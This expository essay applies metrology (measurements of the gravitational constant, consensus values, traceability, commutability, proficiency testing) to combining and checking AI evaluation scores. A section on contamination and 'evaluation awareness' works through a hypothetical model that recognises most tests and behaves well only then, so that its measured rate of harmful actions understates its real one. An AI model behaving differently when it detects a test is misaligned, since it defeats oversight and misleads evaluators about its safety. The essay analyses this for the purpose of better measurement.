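The 2010 result from JILA, a research institute in Colorado, had a stated uncertainty of 0.00014. The researchers later found two miscalculated effects that partly cancelled. Correcting them moved the value by 0.00026 and raised the uncertainty to 0.00025. For eight years, a weighted mean would have given this result about three times the weight justified by its corrected uncertainty. The corrected result is still 6.8 standard uncertainties below the weighted mean, and Q is still 198 after all seven changes.

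CODATA's uncertainty has depended heavily on how the committee handles disagreement among results. *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2012) explains that in 2010 the committee multiplied the uncertainties of all 11 results by 14, so that the highest and lowest would lie about two standard uncertainties from the recommended value of 6.67384 ± 0.00080. In 2018 it multiplied the uncertainties of 16 results by 3.9, just enough to bring every normalized residual within ±2, and recommended 6.67430 ± 0.00015.

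The uncertainty of *G* fell by a factor of 5.3 in eight years. The smaller multiplier accounts for a factor of 3.6, and new and corrected data for only about 1.5. The 2022 adjustment, described in *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024), had no new measurements of *G* and kept the same multiplier and value.

### The 2026 result from NIST

In April 2026, after ten years of work, NIST announced a new measurement of 6.67387. The team had repeated the experiment behind one of the highest of the 16 results, using the same torsion balance as the BIPM. To avoid steering towards the BIPM's value, the team's leader, Stephan Schlamminger, had a colleague subtract a secret number from the recorded weights of some of the masses and seal the number in an envelope. In 2022 Schlamminger was about to open the envelope when he realised that he had overlooked an effect of air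 pressure, so he waited until July 2024. An AI evaluator could similarly have a colleague add a secret number to every total score and reveal it only after the team has finished debugging.

The new value of the gravitational constant is 0.0235 per cent below the BIPM's. Refractor's *10-year experiment reveals why gravity is so hard to measure* gives the new value's standard uncertainty as 0.00038 × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², so the new value agrees with CODATA's but differs from the BIPM's by about four combined standard uncertainties.

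That uncertainty is more than twice the 0.00016 that the BIPM stated for the same balance. The NIST team, quoted in *A new experiment deepens the physics mystery over "big G"* (Siegel, 2026), attributes the increase to "a more complete accounting of systematic limits", including the dark uncertainty between its own data sets. Because of this fuller accounting, an ordinary weighted mean would give the NIST result less than a fifth of the BIPM result's weight. With a $\tau$ of 0.00056, it gets about three-quarters.

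NIST also reports "virtually identical results" with copper and sapphire masses, which overstates the agreement. *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic* (Kumar, 2026) analyses the team's four separate values, from two materials and two ways of running the balance. They range from 6.67264 to 6.67402, and their spread is 2.9 times what their reported uncertainties and correlations imply.

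### Choosing a method with the NIST tools

The *NIST Consensus Builder* is one of two free web tools that NIST offers for this work. The user enters each laboratory's value, standard uncertainty and degrees of freedom, then chooses the DerSimonian–Laird procedure, a Bayesian random-effects model or the linear pool. The Bayesian model accounts for uncertainty in both $\tau$ and the stated uncertainties. On the cholesterol data, it raised the standard uncertainty of the consensus value from 0.0047 to 0.0055 mg/g but barely changed the value itself.

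The *NIST Decision Tree* suggests a method based on whether the results are consistent, whether they are symmetrical around the centre, and whether they look normal. For inconsistent results, it suggests the normal random-effects model if they look symmetrical and normal, a Laplace model if they are symmetrical but have heavy tails, and a skewed model if they are lopsided.

A skewed model would suit AI evaluations, where most faults lower the score. But three scores are far too few to detect skewness in, and the Decision Tree would probably suggest the normal model by default. The Bayesian random-effects model is a sensible choice for comparing three to five evaluators, with the linear pool reported next to it to show how much the answer depends on errors cancelling.

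### Weighting by track record

Past performance is a better guide to skill than a stated uncertainty. Kumar applies this idea to measurements of *G* as a whole. The older measurements, excluding a BIPM result from the same balance as the four new NIST values, scatter as if their uncertainties were about three times too small. Kumar finds that the NIST values are highly inconsistent with the earlier mean at the reported uncertainties, but unremarkable (p = 0.38) if one multiplies both the old and the new uncertainties by that factor. The conflict remains if one multiplies only the earlier mean's uncertainty. The agreement therefore depends on assuming that the new team was as overconfident as its predecessors.

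The BIPM computes Coordinated Universal Time, the basis of civil time worldwide, from several hundred atomic clocks in dozens of laboratories, and it weights each clock by how predictable it is. Each month it compares how each clock ran with a prediction based on the clock's earlier behaviour. Clocks with smaller prediction errors over the past year get more weight, with recent months counting more. A clock that gains the same amount every day can therefore still get a high weight. A new clock starts with zero weight, and no clock can have more than four times the average weight, which limits the damage if an excellent clock suddenly fails.

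For AI evaluators, an organiser could set weights inversely proportional to the mean squared error in earlier comparisons. Here is how that might work for five hypothetical evaluators, with and without a cap of 30 per cent:

| Evaluator | Typical past error | Weight without a cap | Weight with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 point | 62% | 30% |
| B | 2 points | 15% | 28% |
| C | 2 points | 15% | 28% |
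| D | 4 points | 4% | 7% |
| E | 4 points | 4% | 7% |

The timekeepers' cap of four times the average weight would be useless here, since it would allow one evaluator 80 per cent of the total weight. A tight cap also limits the influence of an evaluator whose errors were small by luck. After five comparisons, the estimate of an evaluator's typical error is uncertain by about 30 per cent, and the weight calculated from it by about 60 per cent.

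Deciding what counts as an error is harder. If the organiser measures past errors from the consensus, evaluators gain weight by agreeing with the majority, and a shared mistake becomes more influential each time. Timekeepers reduce this risk by steering their average with a few primary frequency standards, which realise the definition of the second independently. The closest equivalent for AI would be faults that evaluators find afterwards. For example, Singapore's first GSM8K score was 6.3 points below its corrected one. The organiser would have to look for such faults in every evaluator's scores, including those that nobody had thought to check.

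Unlike clocks, evaluators can also respond to incentives, and they might enter only the comparisons they expect to do well in. Skill at marking maths answers is weak evidence of skill at testing agents, so each type of evaluation needs its own record. Nearly equal weights are safer for now because there are hardly any comparisons to base weights on.

### Degrees of equivalence

Once there is a consensus value, the organiser can calculate each evaluator's degree of equivalence,

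$$D_i = x_i - x_{\text{ref}}$$

together with its expanded uncertainty, where $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the consensus value. Metrologists also calculate the difference between any two laboratories, $D_i - D_j$, in which the consensus value cancels out. If the 95 per cent interval for a difference excludes zero, the two values disagree significantly.

Each evaluator's own score pulls the consensus towards itself, so $D_i$ tends to look too small. The Consensus Builder therefore offers a second version, which compares each result with a linear pool of all the others. For the first GSM8K scores, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets:

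| | Difference from the random-effects mean | Difference from the pool of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | −3.9 (−5.5 to −2.2) | −5.7 (−8.1 to −3.2) |
| UK | +1.0 (−0.2 to +2.2) | +1.7 (−2.9 to +6.6) |
| US | +2.6 (+1.6 to +3.6) | +4.1 (+0.3 to +8.1) |

The first column uses only each institute's stated uncertainty. As with the residuals, Singapore's low score makes the American score look clearly too high. The second column is better here because the American interval only just excludes zero, while Singapore's is far from zero.

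So a large degree of equivalence is a reason to look for a fault, which may be in another evaluator's work. Publishing these numbers as a ranking of evaluators would be unfair.

### When most evaluators share a bias

The BIPM's measurements of the gravitational constant, *G*, show that a wrong consensus can look convincing. The bureau built two torsion balances and ran each in two ways, either letting it twist freely or holding it still with an electric force. The two methods agreed in 2001, and the second balance confirmed the result in 2013. But all the values were well above those of other researchers, as the conference abstract *Measurement of Newton's gravitational constant with the BIPM torsion balance* recounts.

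The weighted mean of the BIPM's two final results is 6.67555 ± 0.00014, and Q is only 0.03, where 1 would be normal. Those results alone give no reason to suspect a problem, yet their mean is about nine of its own standard uncertainties above CODATA's value. Nobody has found the cause. One team investigated stray magnetic fields near the apparatus and concluded they were an unlikely cause.

The wider set of 16 results may have the same weakness. Twelve come from torsion balances, which carry 88 per cent of the weight in a plain weighted mean. The other four use a beam balance, a pendulum, a microwave resonator and falling atoms, but they disagree with each other too much to be a good check on the torsion balances.

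AI evaluators can easily share an error by using the same judge model. Suppose a model's correct score is 70, and ten evaluators each state an uncertainty of 1 point. Seven use a judge that is 5 points too lenient and report 75, while three use an accurate judge and report 70.

| Method | Consensus | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 75 | depends on the formula |
| Random-effects mean of ten evaluators | 73.5 | 0.8 |
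| Linear pool of ten evaluators | 73.5 | 2.5 |
| Mean of the two judges' averages | 72.5 | 2.5 |

The random-effects mean is more than four standard uncertainties from the correct score, even though its standard uncertainty includes dark uncertainty. The model treats the ten evaluators' effects as independent draws, but there are only two, one for each judge. Averaging the scores within each judge and then across judges gives a better value and a more realistic uncertainty, though two judges are too few for a reliable interval. The organiser can do this only if the evaluators have disclosed which judge they used.

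If all ten had used the lenient judge, every method would give 75, and the random-effects mean would have a standard uncertainty of 0.3. No choice of weights could correct for the judge's leniency, so the organiser would need evidence from outside the comparison, such as a sample of transcripts that people have graded.

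## Linking scores to a shared reference

Metrologists guard against errors that every participant shares, such as a lenient judge model, by tying results to a reference outside the group.

### Traceability as a chain of calibrations

Under the definition in JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.41 metrological traceability*, a result has *metrological traceability* if it can be related to a reference "through a documented unbroken chain of calibrations", each of which adds to the uncertainty. The reference can be the definition of an SI unit or the certified value of a reference material (Theodorsson, 2022, *What metrological traceability is and what it is not*). It can also be a measurement procedure, which allows results for method-defined quantities such as hardness to be traceable.

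NIST points out that only a result can be traceable, not an instrument, a laboratory or an organisation, and that owning an instrument calibrated at NIST is not enough to make its results traceable. Anyone who claims traceability has to define the property being measured, describe the measuring system, state the result with its uncertainty and specify the reference completely. They also need checks showing that the system and the reference were in order when used.

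An AI evaluator could build a short chain of this kind. Suppose a judge model accepts 70 per cent of 2,000 answers. A panel of experts marks a sample of the same answers and finds the judge 5 points too lenient, with a standard uncertainty of 2 points. The people who wrote the marking rubric then re-mark some of the panel's work and find the panel 1 point too strict, with a standard uncertainty of 3. The corrected score is 70 − 5 + 1, or 66 per cent, and its standard uncertainty is

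$$u = \sqrt{1.0^2 + 2^2 + 3^2} = 3.7 \text{ points}$$

The first term is the ordinary binomial uncertainty. The score of 66 is relative to the rubric as its authors apply it. Without the chain, the evaluator would have reported 70 ± 1.0, which looks more precise but is relative only to the judge's own standard for an acceptable answer.

A score is a count, so it needs the rubric to define what is counted. NIST discusses a technician who finds 63 neutrophils among 100 white blood cells. The 63 is traceable to the number one, but knowing this is useless without a standard for what a neutrophil is, such as a varied collection of images. The SI does not supply that standard. The equivalent for GSM8K is an answer key, and for a safety evaluation it is a definition of "harmful".

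NIST concludes that a consensus value is traceable if the participants' results are. Most AI scores are not traceable, so averaging them does not produce a traceable value. JCGM notes that even a traceable result may have too large an uncertainty or contain mistakes.

### What a record of versions and settings can do

"Traceability" can also mean the ability to look up an item's history, which is closer to *provenance*. Most AI proposals for traceability are about provenance. JCGM recommends the full term "metrological traceability" wherever the two meanings might be confused.

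Li and Plebani (2026), in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, distinguish metrological from algorithmic traceability in medical software. A record of the data, code, model version and computing environment lets an auditor reconstruct how a system produced an output. They call this record an audit trail for computation, and it does not link a measured value to a reference. They also warn that even a carefully curated dataset is not a certified reference material.

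In the GSM8K exercise, Singapore's logs were good enough for the three teams to find the faults in its set-up. But the score of 89.9 would still have been wrong if nobody had checked the logs, however complete they were.

Provenance is still worth having, and a large public effort to collect it is under way. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, offer a common file format for evaluation results and a database that held more than 200,000 of them in May 2026, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Each record describes one run under five headings:

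- who ran the evaluation, and whether they also built the model
- which model they tested, and through which provider or software
- the generation settings, such as temperature
- the results, including what the metric means and whether a high value is good
- optionally, the prompt, output and score for every item

The database keeps conflicting results side by side. For example, evaluators have reported both 63.7 and 48.8 per cent for the model LLaMA 65B on the knowledge test MMLU because they used different evaluation harnesses.

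Sometimes provenance alone is enough to link two numbers. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text, and Batzner and colleagues report values of 5.47 and 8.79 for Llama-2-7B on the same text. The total loss was identical, but one program averaged it over tokens and the other over words. The text has about 1.28 tokens per word, and 5.47 raised to the power 1.28 gives 8.79, so the conversion is an exact change of units. No such formula converts between the two MMLU scores.

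The records have large gaps. The service that ran the model is missing or marked unknown in 98 per cent of rows. On average across the 31 source formats, weighted equally, only 23 per cent of rows give the temperature and 30 per cent give the sample size behind the uncertainty.

Batzner and colleagues also reran fourteen benchmarks on three models and compared the results item by item with official ones, which revealed two problems that an overall score would have hidden. They could not compare one benchmark because a change in the order of the data had made the same recipe select different examples. On another, the official outputs of the Pythia models were empty and scored zero, while the reruns produced text and scored slightly above zero.

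There is therefore a strong case for releasing *item-level data*, the result on every question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that every benchmark run generates this evidence and that evaluators routinely discard it after computing the total. Its accompanying archive, OpenEval, holds 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. With such data, outsiders can find faulty questions and check whether two evaluators' scores differ on the same items. That check would have settled whether the corrected British and Singaporean GSM8K scores really disagreed.

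One objection to publishing items is that they leak into training data. According to the position paper, this problem is manageable and less harmful than decisions based on poorly validated scores. Evaluators could also publish each score with a cryptographic hash of the item, a code computed from its text. Two evaluators could then match their results item by item without revealing the items to anyone who did not already have them. Outsiders would still need the text to find faulty items.

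### How laboratory medicine manages without an SI reference

Medical laboratories have long had to compare test results without an accepted reference. Many hormones exist in several molecular forms, so laboratories have no single pure substance to weigh. The international standard ISO 17511 sets requirements for traceability in medical tests and allows for different references at the top of the chain. The table simplifies the standard's levels and adds the nearest AI equivalents.

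| Top of the chain | Medical example | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| An SI unit, through a reference procedure and certified material | Vitamin D in blood serum | None |
| A physical preparation that an international body has adopted | Hormones measured against WHO International Standards | Reference models with published weights |
| An agreed protocol | Tests covered by ISO 21151 | A joint exercise between evaluators |
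| A value that the manufacturer set or inherited | Early tests for anti-Müllerian hormone | A developer's in-house benchmark |

Li and Plebani call the first case *standardisation*. Without a reference system, laboratories can still aim for *harmonisation*, which means getting different methods to agree even though nobody can show that they agree on the right value.

ISO's *In vitro diagnostic medical devices* (2020), numbered ISO 21151 and confirmed as current in 2026, covers harmonisation by protocol. It applies when there is no reference procedure and no suitable reference material, and it makes the protocol itself the highest level of traceability. ISO requires the protocol to cover these steps, among others:

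1. Describe the measurand and specify how closely the devices must agree.
2. Decide which devices to include.
3. Have every participant measure a shared set of reference materials, and assign one value to each material.
4. Adjust each device's calibration so that results for patients' samples agree.
5. Check that the adjustment worked, maintain it over time and bring in devices that were not in the original group.

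AI evaluators have done versions of the first three steps but rarely the fourth. Suppose evaluators A and B test ten open-weight models, and A scores each of them about 4 points lower than B. They could agree to add 2 points to A's scores and subtract 2 from B's, then test five more models to see whether the gap is gone. If A's scores are instead 12 points lower on some models and 4 points higher on others, no single correction will work, and they need to look for a fault in one of the harnesses.

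A WHO International Standard is a large batch of near-identical ampoules, and WHO defines the *International Unit* by assigning a number of units to each ampoule. The unit measures biological activity, which need not correspond to a fixed mass. When the batch runs low, laboratories calibrate a new one against it. If each replacement had an independent standard uncertainty of 3 per cent, the unit could drift by about 6 per cent over four replacements. Published model weights avoid this drift because a copy is identical to the original.

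Old units can be hard to replace even when their origin is unclear. *Establishment of a WHO Reference Reagent for anti-Mullerian hormone* describes a fertility hormone that laboratories report in nanograms of uncertain origin. Manufacturers passed the value from one test to the next by comparing serum samples. Doctors now use the result of one company's test to calculate the dose of a fertility drug, so changing the unit would mean changing the dosing rule. AI developers would face the same difficulty if they tied a safety threshold to a score on one version of a benchmark.

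Laboratories can also link part of a measurement to a shared reference. Measurements of tumour DNA fragments in the blood have no universally accepted reference, but *Harmonising ctDNA Measurement in Haematological Malignancies* suggests linking the number of DNA copies to an SI-traceable counting method and documenting the rest. Similarly, evaluators testing whether an agent leaks data could check the logs to see whether a file left the machine, and use a rubric to score the severity of the leak.

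### Commutability

A reference material is useful only if it behaves like the samples that laboratories measure. It is *commutable* if the relationship between two methods' results is the same for the material as for patients' samples. For example, two methods that agree on patients' samples should also agree on the material.

Suppose two analysers both correctly measure a patient's cholesterol as 5.0 mmol/L in fresh serum. A reference material made from freeze-dried serum also has a certified value of 5.0, but freeze-drying has changed its texture, and the second analyser reads it as 5.4. The laboratory adjusts that analyser by multiplying every result by 5.0/5.4, so the patient's cholesterol now reads 4.6. The calibration has introduced a 7 per cent error, even though complete paperwork links it to a certified value.

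Clinical chemists met this problem in cholesterol testing, where processed serum sent out for proficiency tests made some analysers look biased even though they measured fresh serum well. *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch of a secondary calibrator* therefore treats commutability as essential for certified materials used as calibrators. A full assessment takes considerable work, and commutability is in question again with each new batch.

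In an AI evaluation, the model corresponds to the sample and the test set-up to the method. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard results described earlier can serve as a commutability check on two scaffolds. Switching from the specialised scaffold to the general one lowered the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 by 34 points each. An evaluator who used those two models as references would have subtracted 34 points from o4-mini's score as well, and would have been wrong by nearly 14 points.

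### What the AI candidates are anchored to

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades a system by comparing it with reference models. In version 1.0, released in December 2024, the reference combined results from small open-weight models that had done well on the test. A system earned "Good" if its rate of unsafe responses was between half and one and a half times the reference rate, and "Fair" if it was higher but no more than three times the reference rate. Only the top grade had an absolute limit, which was 0.1 per cent unsafe responses.

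An advantage of a relative grade is that if the judge misses a third of unsafe responses from every system, the ratio between two systems' rates does not change. The weakness is that the reference represents what small models could do at one moment. Suppose the reference rate is 2 per cent and a system's rate is 1.8 per cent, which earns "Good". If the organisers adopt newer reference models with a rate of 1 per cent, the same system drops to "Fair" without having changed. If they keep the old reference, most new systems may eventually get the same high grade. In either case, the grade does not measure how much harm a rate of 2 per cent causes.

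**The Epoch Capabilities Index.** Epoch AI combines scores from 59 benchmarks into one number for each of 264 models. It runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes 32 from other organisations' leaderboards and uses developers' reported scores for 14. The index relies on a statistical model in which the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a_b$ controls how steeply scores rise with capability. Adding 10 to every $C$ and $D$ changes none of the predicted scores. Nor does doubling every $C$ and $D$ and halving every $a$. The scale therefore has no natural zero or unit, and its maker has to fix both by convention, for example by assigning numbers to two named models.

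The index links benchmarks through the models they have in common, so it can outlast any single benchmark. But its old values can change when Epoch adds or corrects a benchmark. Epoch found errors in 43 per cent of the problems in the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. It now divides those scores by 0.57, so a raw score of 40 per cent becomes about 70 per cent. This correction is reasonable if models never get credit on a faulty problem.

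Epoch also takes each model's best score on a benchmark across settings and providers. This suits an index of the upper end of capability, but favours models that people have tested more often. If four settings are equally good and each score has an independent error of 2 points, the best of the four will be about 2 points too high on average. The index is useful for tracking progress but much less useful for deciding whether a model is safe, because a value on its scale does not correspond to any particular ability or harm.

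**Human baselines.** The independent evaluator METR bases a scale on comparison with people. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is measured by how long skilled people need. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, recommends specifying who took part in a human baseline and how expert they were, giving them the same tools and time as the model, and reporting repeated measurements with uncertainties.

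A baseline from only a few people is an imprecise reference. If twelve experts average 70 per cent with a standard deviation of 15 points, their average has a standard uncertainty of 4.3 points, so a model that scores 75 has not clearly beaten them. Baselines also become outdated, because people now work with AI tools and because human judgements can shift within years, as Welty and colleagues found when they collected new word-similarity ratings.

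Revising the test can stretch the scale as well. Costa compared seven models on versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time horizon and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of their scores. The slope was 1.206, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a 64-fold increase on the old version becomes about 150-fold on the new one (interval 70 to 320). Any trend that spans both versions therefore needs a separate entry in its uncertainty budget for the link between them. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10 per cent stretch would take about 31 models measured on both versions.

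For two versions of MMLU, the slope depends on the scale the analyst chooses. It is 1.0 for log-odds, 1.3 for raw percentages and 2.0 for logarithms. The newer version also has different questions and answer options, so a good fit would not prove that both tests measure the same ability.

For safety, the most convincing reference would be actual harm, but Yu and colleagues found few benchmarks that try to link their scores to it. One exception is MEDFAIR, which connects fairness metrics to established measures of clinical performance.

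Yu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a chain from a copyright test to a company's yearly legal costs. The model fails 0.6 per cent of the time, about 1 per cent of queries are relevant attacks, 0.2 per cent of infringements lead to legal action, a medium-sized platform handles 3.6 million queries a year and a case costs $31,591. Multiplying these gives about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000 and describe as an order-of-magnitude illustration. If each of the five numbers is independently uncertain by a factor of three, the product is uncertain by a factor of 12, or from $1,200 to $160,000. The chain ends in a meaningful quantity, but it could not support a close comparison between two models.

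Field estimates can also reflect a model's popularity more than its behaviour. In a second example, Yu and colleagues estimate the potential harm when teenagers discuss suicide attempts with chatbots. Their figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 times that for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. But both models gave inadequate responses at the same rate, 12.5 per cent, and the estimate assumes that OpenAI's platform has about 20 times as many of these users. A public health agency needs the total potential harm, whereas somebody choosing between the models needs the rate of inadequate responses. Both figures will go out of date as users, safeguards and models change, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time reliable data on harm arrive.

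### When the model has seen the test or recognises it

*Contamination* happens when test items, or close copies, get into a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of new problems but has memorised the answers to a fifth of a benchmark. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68 per cent. Every evaluator who uses the benchmark will get about 68 per cent, so a comparison of their results will show no dark uncertainty.

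This is a failure of commutability, because the benchmark score relates differently to real performance for this model than for others. Evaluators can test for it as a clinical chemist would, by running several models on both the public items and newly written ones. The new items may be harder, so a drop in one model's score proves little. But if five models with no known exposure lose 3 points and a sixth loses 11, the sixth has probably seen the public items.

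*Evaluation awareness* means that a model behaves differently because it detects a test. Some recent models write in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. Suppose a model would take a harmful action in 5 per cent of real cases, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and always behaves well when it does. Its measured rate is 1 per cent. An older model that recognises no tests and misbehaves in 2 per cent of cases will have twice the measured rate, although its real rate is less than half the newer model's. If the evaluator then makes the scenarios more realistic and recognition falls to 40 per cent, the newer model's measured rate triples to 3 per cent without any change in the model.

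The medical analogy does not hold here, because a blood sample does not respond to being tested. Freeze-dried serum may cause an analyser to give a wrong reading, but the error is the same every time, so a laboratory can measure it and correct for it. A model's ability to recognise tests may change with the next version or a different prompt. Developers also see the results and train the next model to do better, sometimes on data that describe the tests. A correction measured on last year's models may therefore be useless for this year's.

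Secrecy also conflicts with traceability, because a traceability claim requires a complete specification of the reference. WHO can publish everything about an ampoule without altering its contents, but publishing test items changes what they measure. Even if only vetted evaluators see the items, somebody has to replace them regularly and link each new set to the old one. Models with planted traits offer another check, although they may not recognise tests as ordinary models do.

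### Whether traceability deserves the effort

Some chemists think their field has overvalued traceability. Thompson argues in *A new focus for quality in chemical measurement* that a broken chain to the SI is seldom the problem. Laboratories can reproduce the units of mass, volume and amount with an uncertainty below 0.1 per cent, while routine work seldom needs better than 1 per cent. Adding 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent in quadrature gives 1.005 per cent, so improving the chain further would have almost no effect on the total uncertainty.

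Yet large errors are common. In a 2012 round of a rock-analysis scheme, about 7 per cent of results differed from the assigned value by more than five times the acceptable uncertainty. In a food-testing scheme, 78 out of 1,529 results did. Thompson blames incomplete chemical preparation, departures from the validated procedure and differences between real samples and calibrators. He recommends routine internal checks, supported by proficiency tests and certified reference materials.

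Part of this disagreement is about words. A mismatch between samples and calibrators is close to what medical laboratories call non-commutability, and under ISO 21151 this is a reason to reject a certified material as the top of the chain. Thompson also assumes a good measurement infrastructure, which AI lacks. But his priorities still apply well to AI evaluation. The largest errors described so far came from answer parsers, output limits and failed requests, and a link to an external reference would not have prevented them. An evaluator with a limited budget should check transcripts first. A shared reference is worth the expense when a decision depends on the absolute level of a score, as when a developer promises to withhold a model that scores above some threshold.

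The information scholars Abdu and Jacobs (2026) raise a more basic worry in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*. They argue that companies and governments give evaluations unearned authority by describing them in the language of standards. Standards bodies have procedures for reaching consensus among experts and affected groups, whereas evaluations often come from a single organisation, sometimes the one selling the model. A company can also choose the tests that suit it. In other industries, evaluations check whether a product meets a standard already agreed, but in AI the evaluation often comes first and is used in place of a standard.

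One reply is that the word "standard" has two meanings, which French separates as *norme* and *étalon*. Abdu and Jacobs are writing about the *norme*, a document that sets out an agreed way of doing something, while metrologists mostly mean the *étalon*, an object or value to measure against. A calibration chain can show that two evaluators count the same things as harmful without implying that either has the right to decide what harm is.

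That reply is incomplete, because somebody still has to choose the reference. The score of 66 ± 3.7 in the first example is traceable to a rubric, but it would be just as traceable if the developer had written the rubric to favor its own model. Reporting the uncertainty might even make the rubric look more authoritative than it is.

Abdu and Jacobs doubt that making evaluations more like standards would solve the political problem, and they note that companies have captured standards bodies too. But they accept that properly made standards should be part of AI governance, provided that people agree on the standard before the evaluation and that the public interest is represented in that agreement. ISO 21151 partly meets these conditions by giving the protocol to an international body and requiring a description of the measurand at the outset. Evaluators of AI could at least publish who wrote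 the definition of harm, who paid for the work and which affected groups had a chance to object.

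## Checking graders and evaluators

People who rely on an evaluator's scores need evidence that the evaluator is competent. Laboratories provide it by measuring samples for outside organisations that mark the results, and by letting accreditation bodies inspect how they work. AI evaluators also need to check their graders, meaning the answer keys, test programs and judge models used to decide whether an output counts as correct or safe.

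### Scoring a laboratory against an assigned value

In *proficiency testing*, a provider sends the same sample to many laboratories, compares each result with an *assigned value* and gives each laboratory a score. The sample can be a data set, according to ISO's *Statistical methods for use in proficiency testing by interlaboratory comparison*, and the same statistics work for expert judgements if there is an independent answer to compare them with. For AI evaluations, a provider could therefore send out saved transcripts with known labels to test only the evaluators' grading, or an open-weight model with a set of test items to test their whole set-up.

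The three most common scores divide the same difference by different quantities:

$$z = \frac{x - x_{pt}}{\sigma_{pt}} \qquad \zeta = \frac{x - x_{pt}}{\sqrt{u^2(x) + u^2(x_{pt})}} \qquad E_n = \frac{x - x_{pt}}{\sqrt{U^2(x) + U^2(x_{pt})}}$$

Here $x$ is the participant's result, $x_{pt}$ is the assigned value, $u$ is a standard uncertainty and $U$ is an expanded uncertainty. The provider chooses $\sigma_{pt}$, the standard deviation for proficiency assessment, and announces it in advance. *z-Scores and other scores in chemical proficiency testing* (Thompson, 2016) recommends setting $\sigma_{pt}$ to the uncertainty that best suits the people who will use the results.

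By the convention in Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a z or zeta score within ±2 is acceptable, one between 2 and 3 in size is a warning, and one of 3 or more requires action. An $E_n$ within ±1 is acceptable.

Suppose the assigned value for a model's score is 70 per cent, with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 points, and the provider has set $\sigma_{pt}$ at 2 points. Three hypothetical evaluators would get these marks, with a coverage factor of 2 for $E_n$:

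| Evaluator | Score | Stated *u* | z | Zeta | *E*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| B | 73 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| C | 77 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

A and B have acceptable z scores because they are close enough to the assigned value for the scheme's purpose. A's zeta score is poor because its stated uncertainty is too small to cover its error. C is too far off to be useful, but its stated uncertainty is wide enough to cover the error, so only its z score is poor.

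The z score measures accuracy without using the participant's stated uncertainty. Zeta and $E_n$ scores are better when the stated uncertainty is large enough to cover the error. Thompson points out that participants can improve their zeta scores by overstating their uncertainty, and B may have done so. A scheme for AI evaluators should publish both z and zeta, since either one alone would miss a failing evaluator in this table.

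The choice of $\sigma_{pt}$ can determine whether a result requires action. Singapore's first GSM8K score was 6.0 points below the mean that the three institutes reached after debugging. With a $\sigma_{pt}$ of 2 points, its z score is −3.0, which is low enough to require action, but with 5 points it is −1.2, which looks acceptable. (The mean includes Singapore's own corrected score, so this is only an illustration.) The Royal Society of Chemistry warns that z scores are a valid guide to action only if $\sigma_{pt}$ is fit for purpose. A customer with stricter needs can recalculate the score with a smaller $\sigma_{pt}$.

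### Where the assigned value comes from

ISO's standard describes five sources for the assigned value: a known recipe used to mix the sample, a certified reference material, or results from one laboratory, a group of expert laboratories or the participants. ISO sees advantages in a value that doesn't depend on the participants. If the assigned value's standard uncertainty, $u(x_{pt})$, is above 0.3 $\sigma_{pt}$, the provider should include its variance in the denominator of the z score, which gives the *z′ score*.

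Using the participants' consensus as the assigned value is especially risky for AI. In the earlier example of ten evaluators, seven shared a judge that was 5 points too lenient. If the provider used the median as the assigned value and set $\sigma_{pt}$ at 2 points, those seven would get a perfect z score of 0, while the three accurate evaluators would get −2.5 and a warning.

Small schemes also have too few participants to establish a consensus precisely. The *IUPAC/CITAC Guide* (Kuselman and Fajgelj, 2010) advises schemes with fewer than 30 laboratories to use certified reference materials instead. Only nine members took part in the largest joint exercises between AI institutes, so this advice would apply to them, but AI has no certified reference materials. The best substitute is probably a set of transcripts that the scheme's provider has built to a known specification.

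### Why one good score proves little

Proficiency tests are much better at exposing bad laboratories than at confirming good ones. Thompson calculates that a laboratory still has a 67 per cent chance of a z score within ±2 when its results scatter twice as widely as they should. The chance is 83 per cent for a laboratory with the right scatter but a constant bias of one $\sigma_{pt}$.

Even a run of acceptable scores is weak evidence. The biased laboratory would pass five rounds in a row 39 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a laboratory that fully meets the standard. Averaging the scores works better. Over ten rounds, the biased laboratory's average z score would be about 1, with a standard uncertainty of 0.32, so the bias would be clear. Thompson recommends plotting successive scores on a control chart for this reason.

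Laboratories may also try harder when they know somebody is checking. *The International Harmonized Protocol for the Proficiency Testing of Analytical Chemistry Laboratories* (Thompson, Ellison and Wood, 2006) notes that participants generally know which samples come from the test provider. An AI evaluator could read every transcript during a proficiency test and almost none in ordinary work. The provider could reduce this problem by asking customers to submit test models as though they were ordinary jobs.

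### What accreditation shows

*Accreditation* is an independent body's formal finding that an organisation is competent to do specified work. Testing and calibration laboratories usually seek accreditation to the standard ISO/IEC 17025, which requires suitable methods, competent staff, good records, impartiality and an evaluation of measurement uncertainty.

Accreditation covers only the tests on a laboratory's certificate and is no evidence of its skill at anything else. A2LA's *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026) for an electrical laboratory near Barcelona is eight pages long and lists the covered methods for each type of test. An AI evaluator accredited for multiple-choice science questions would need a separate assessment for testing agents.

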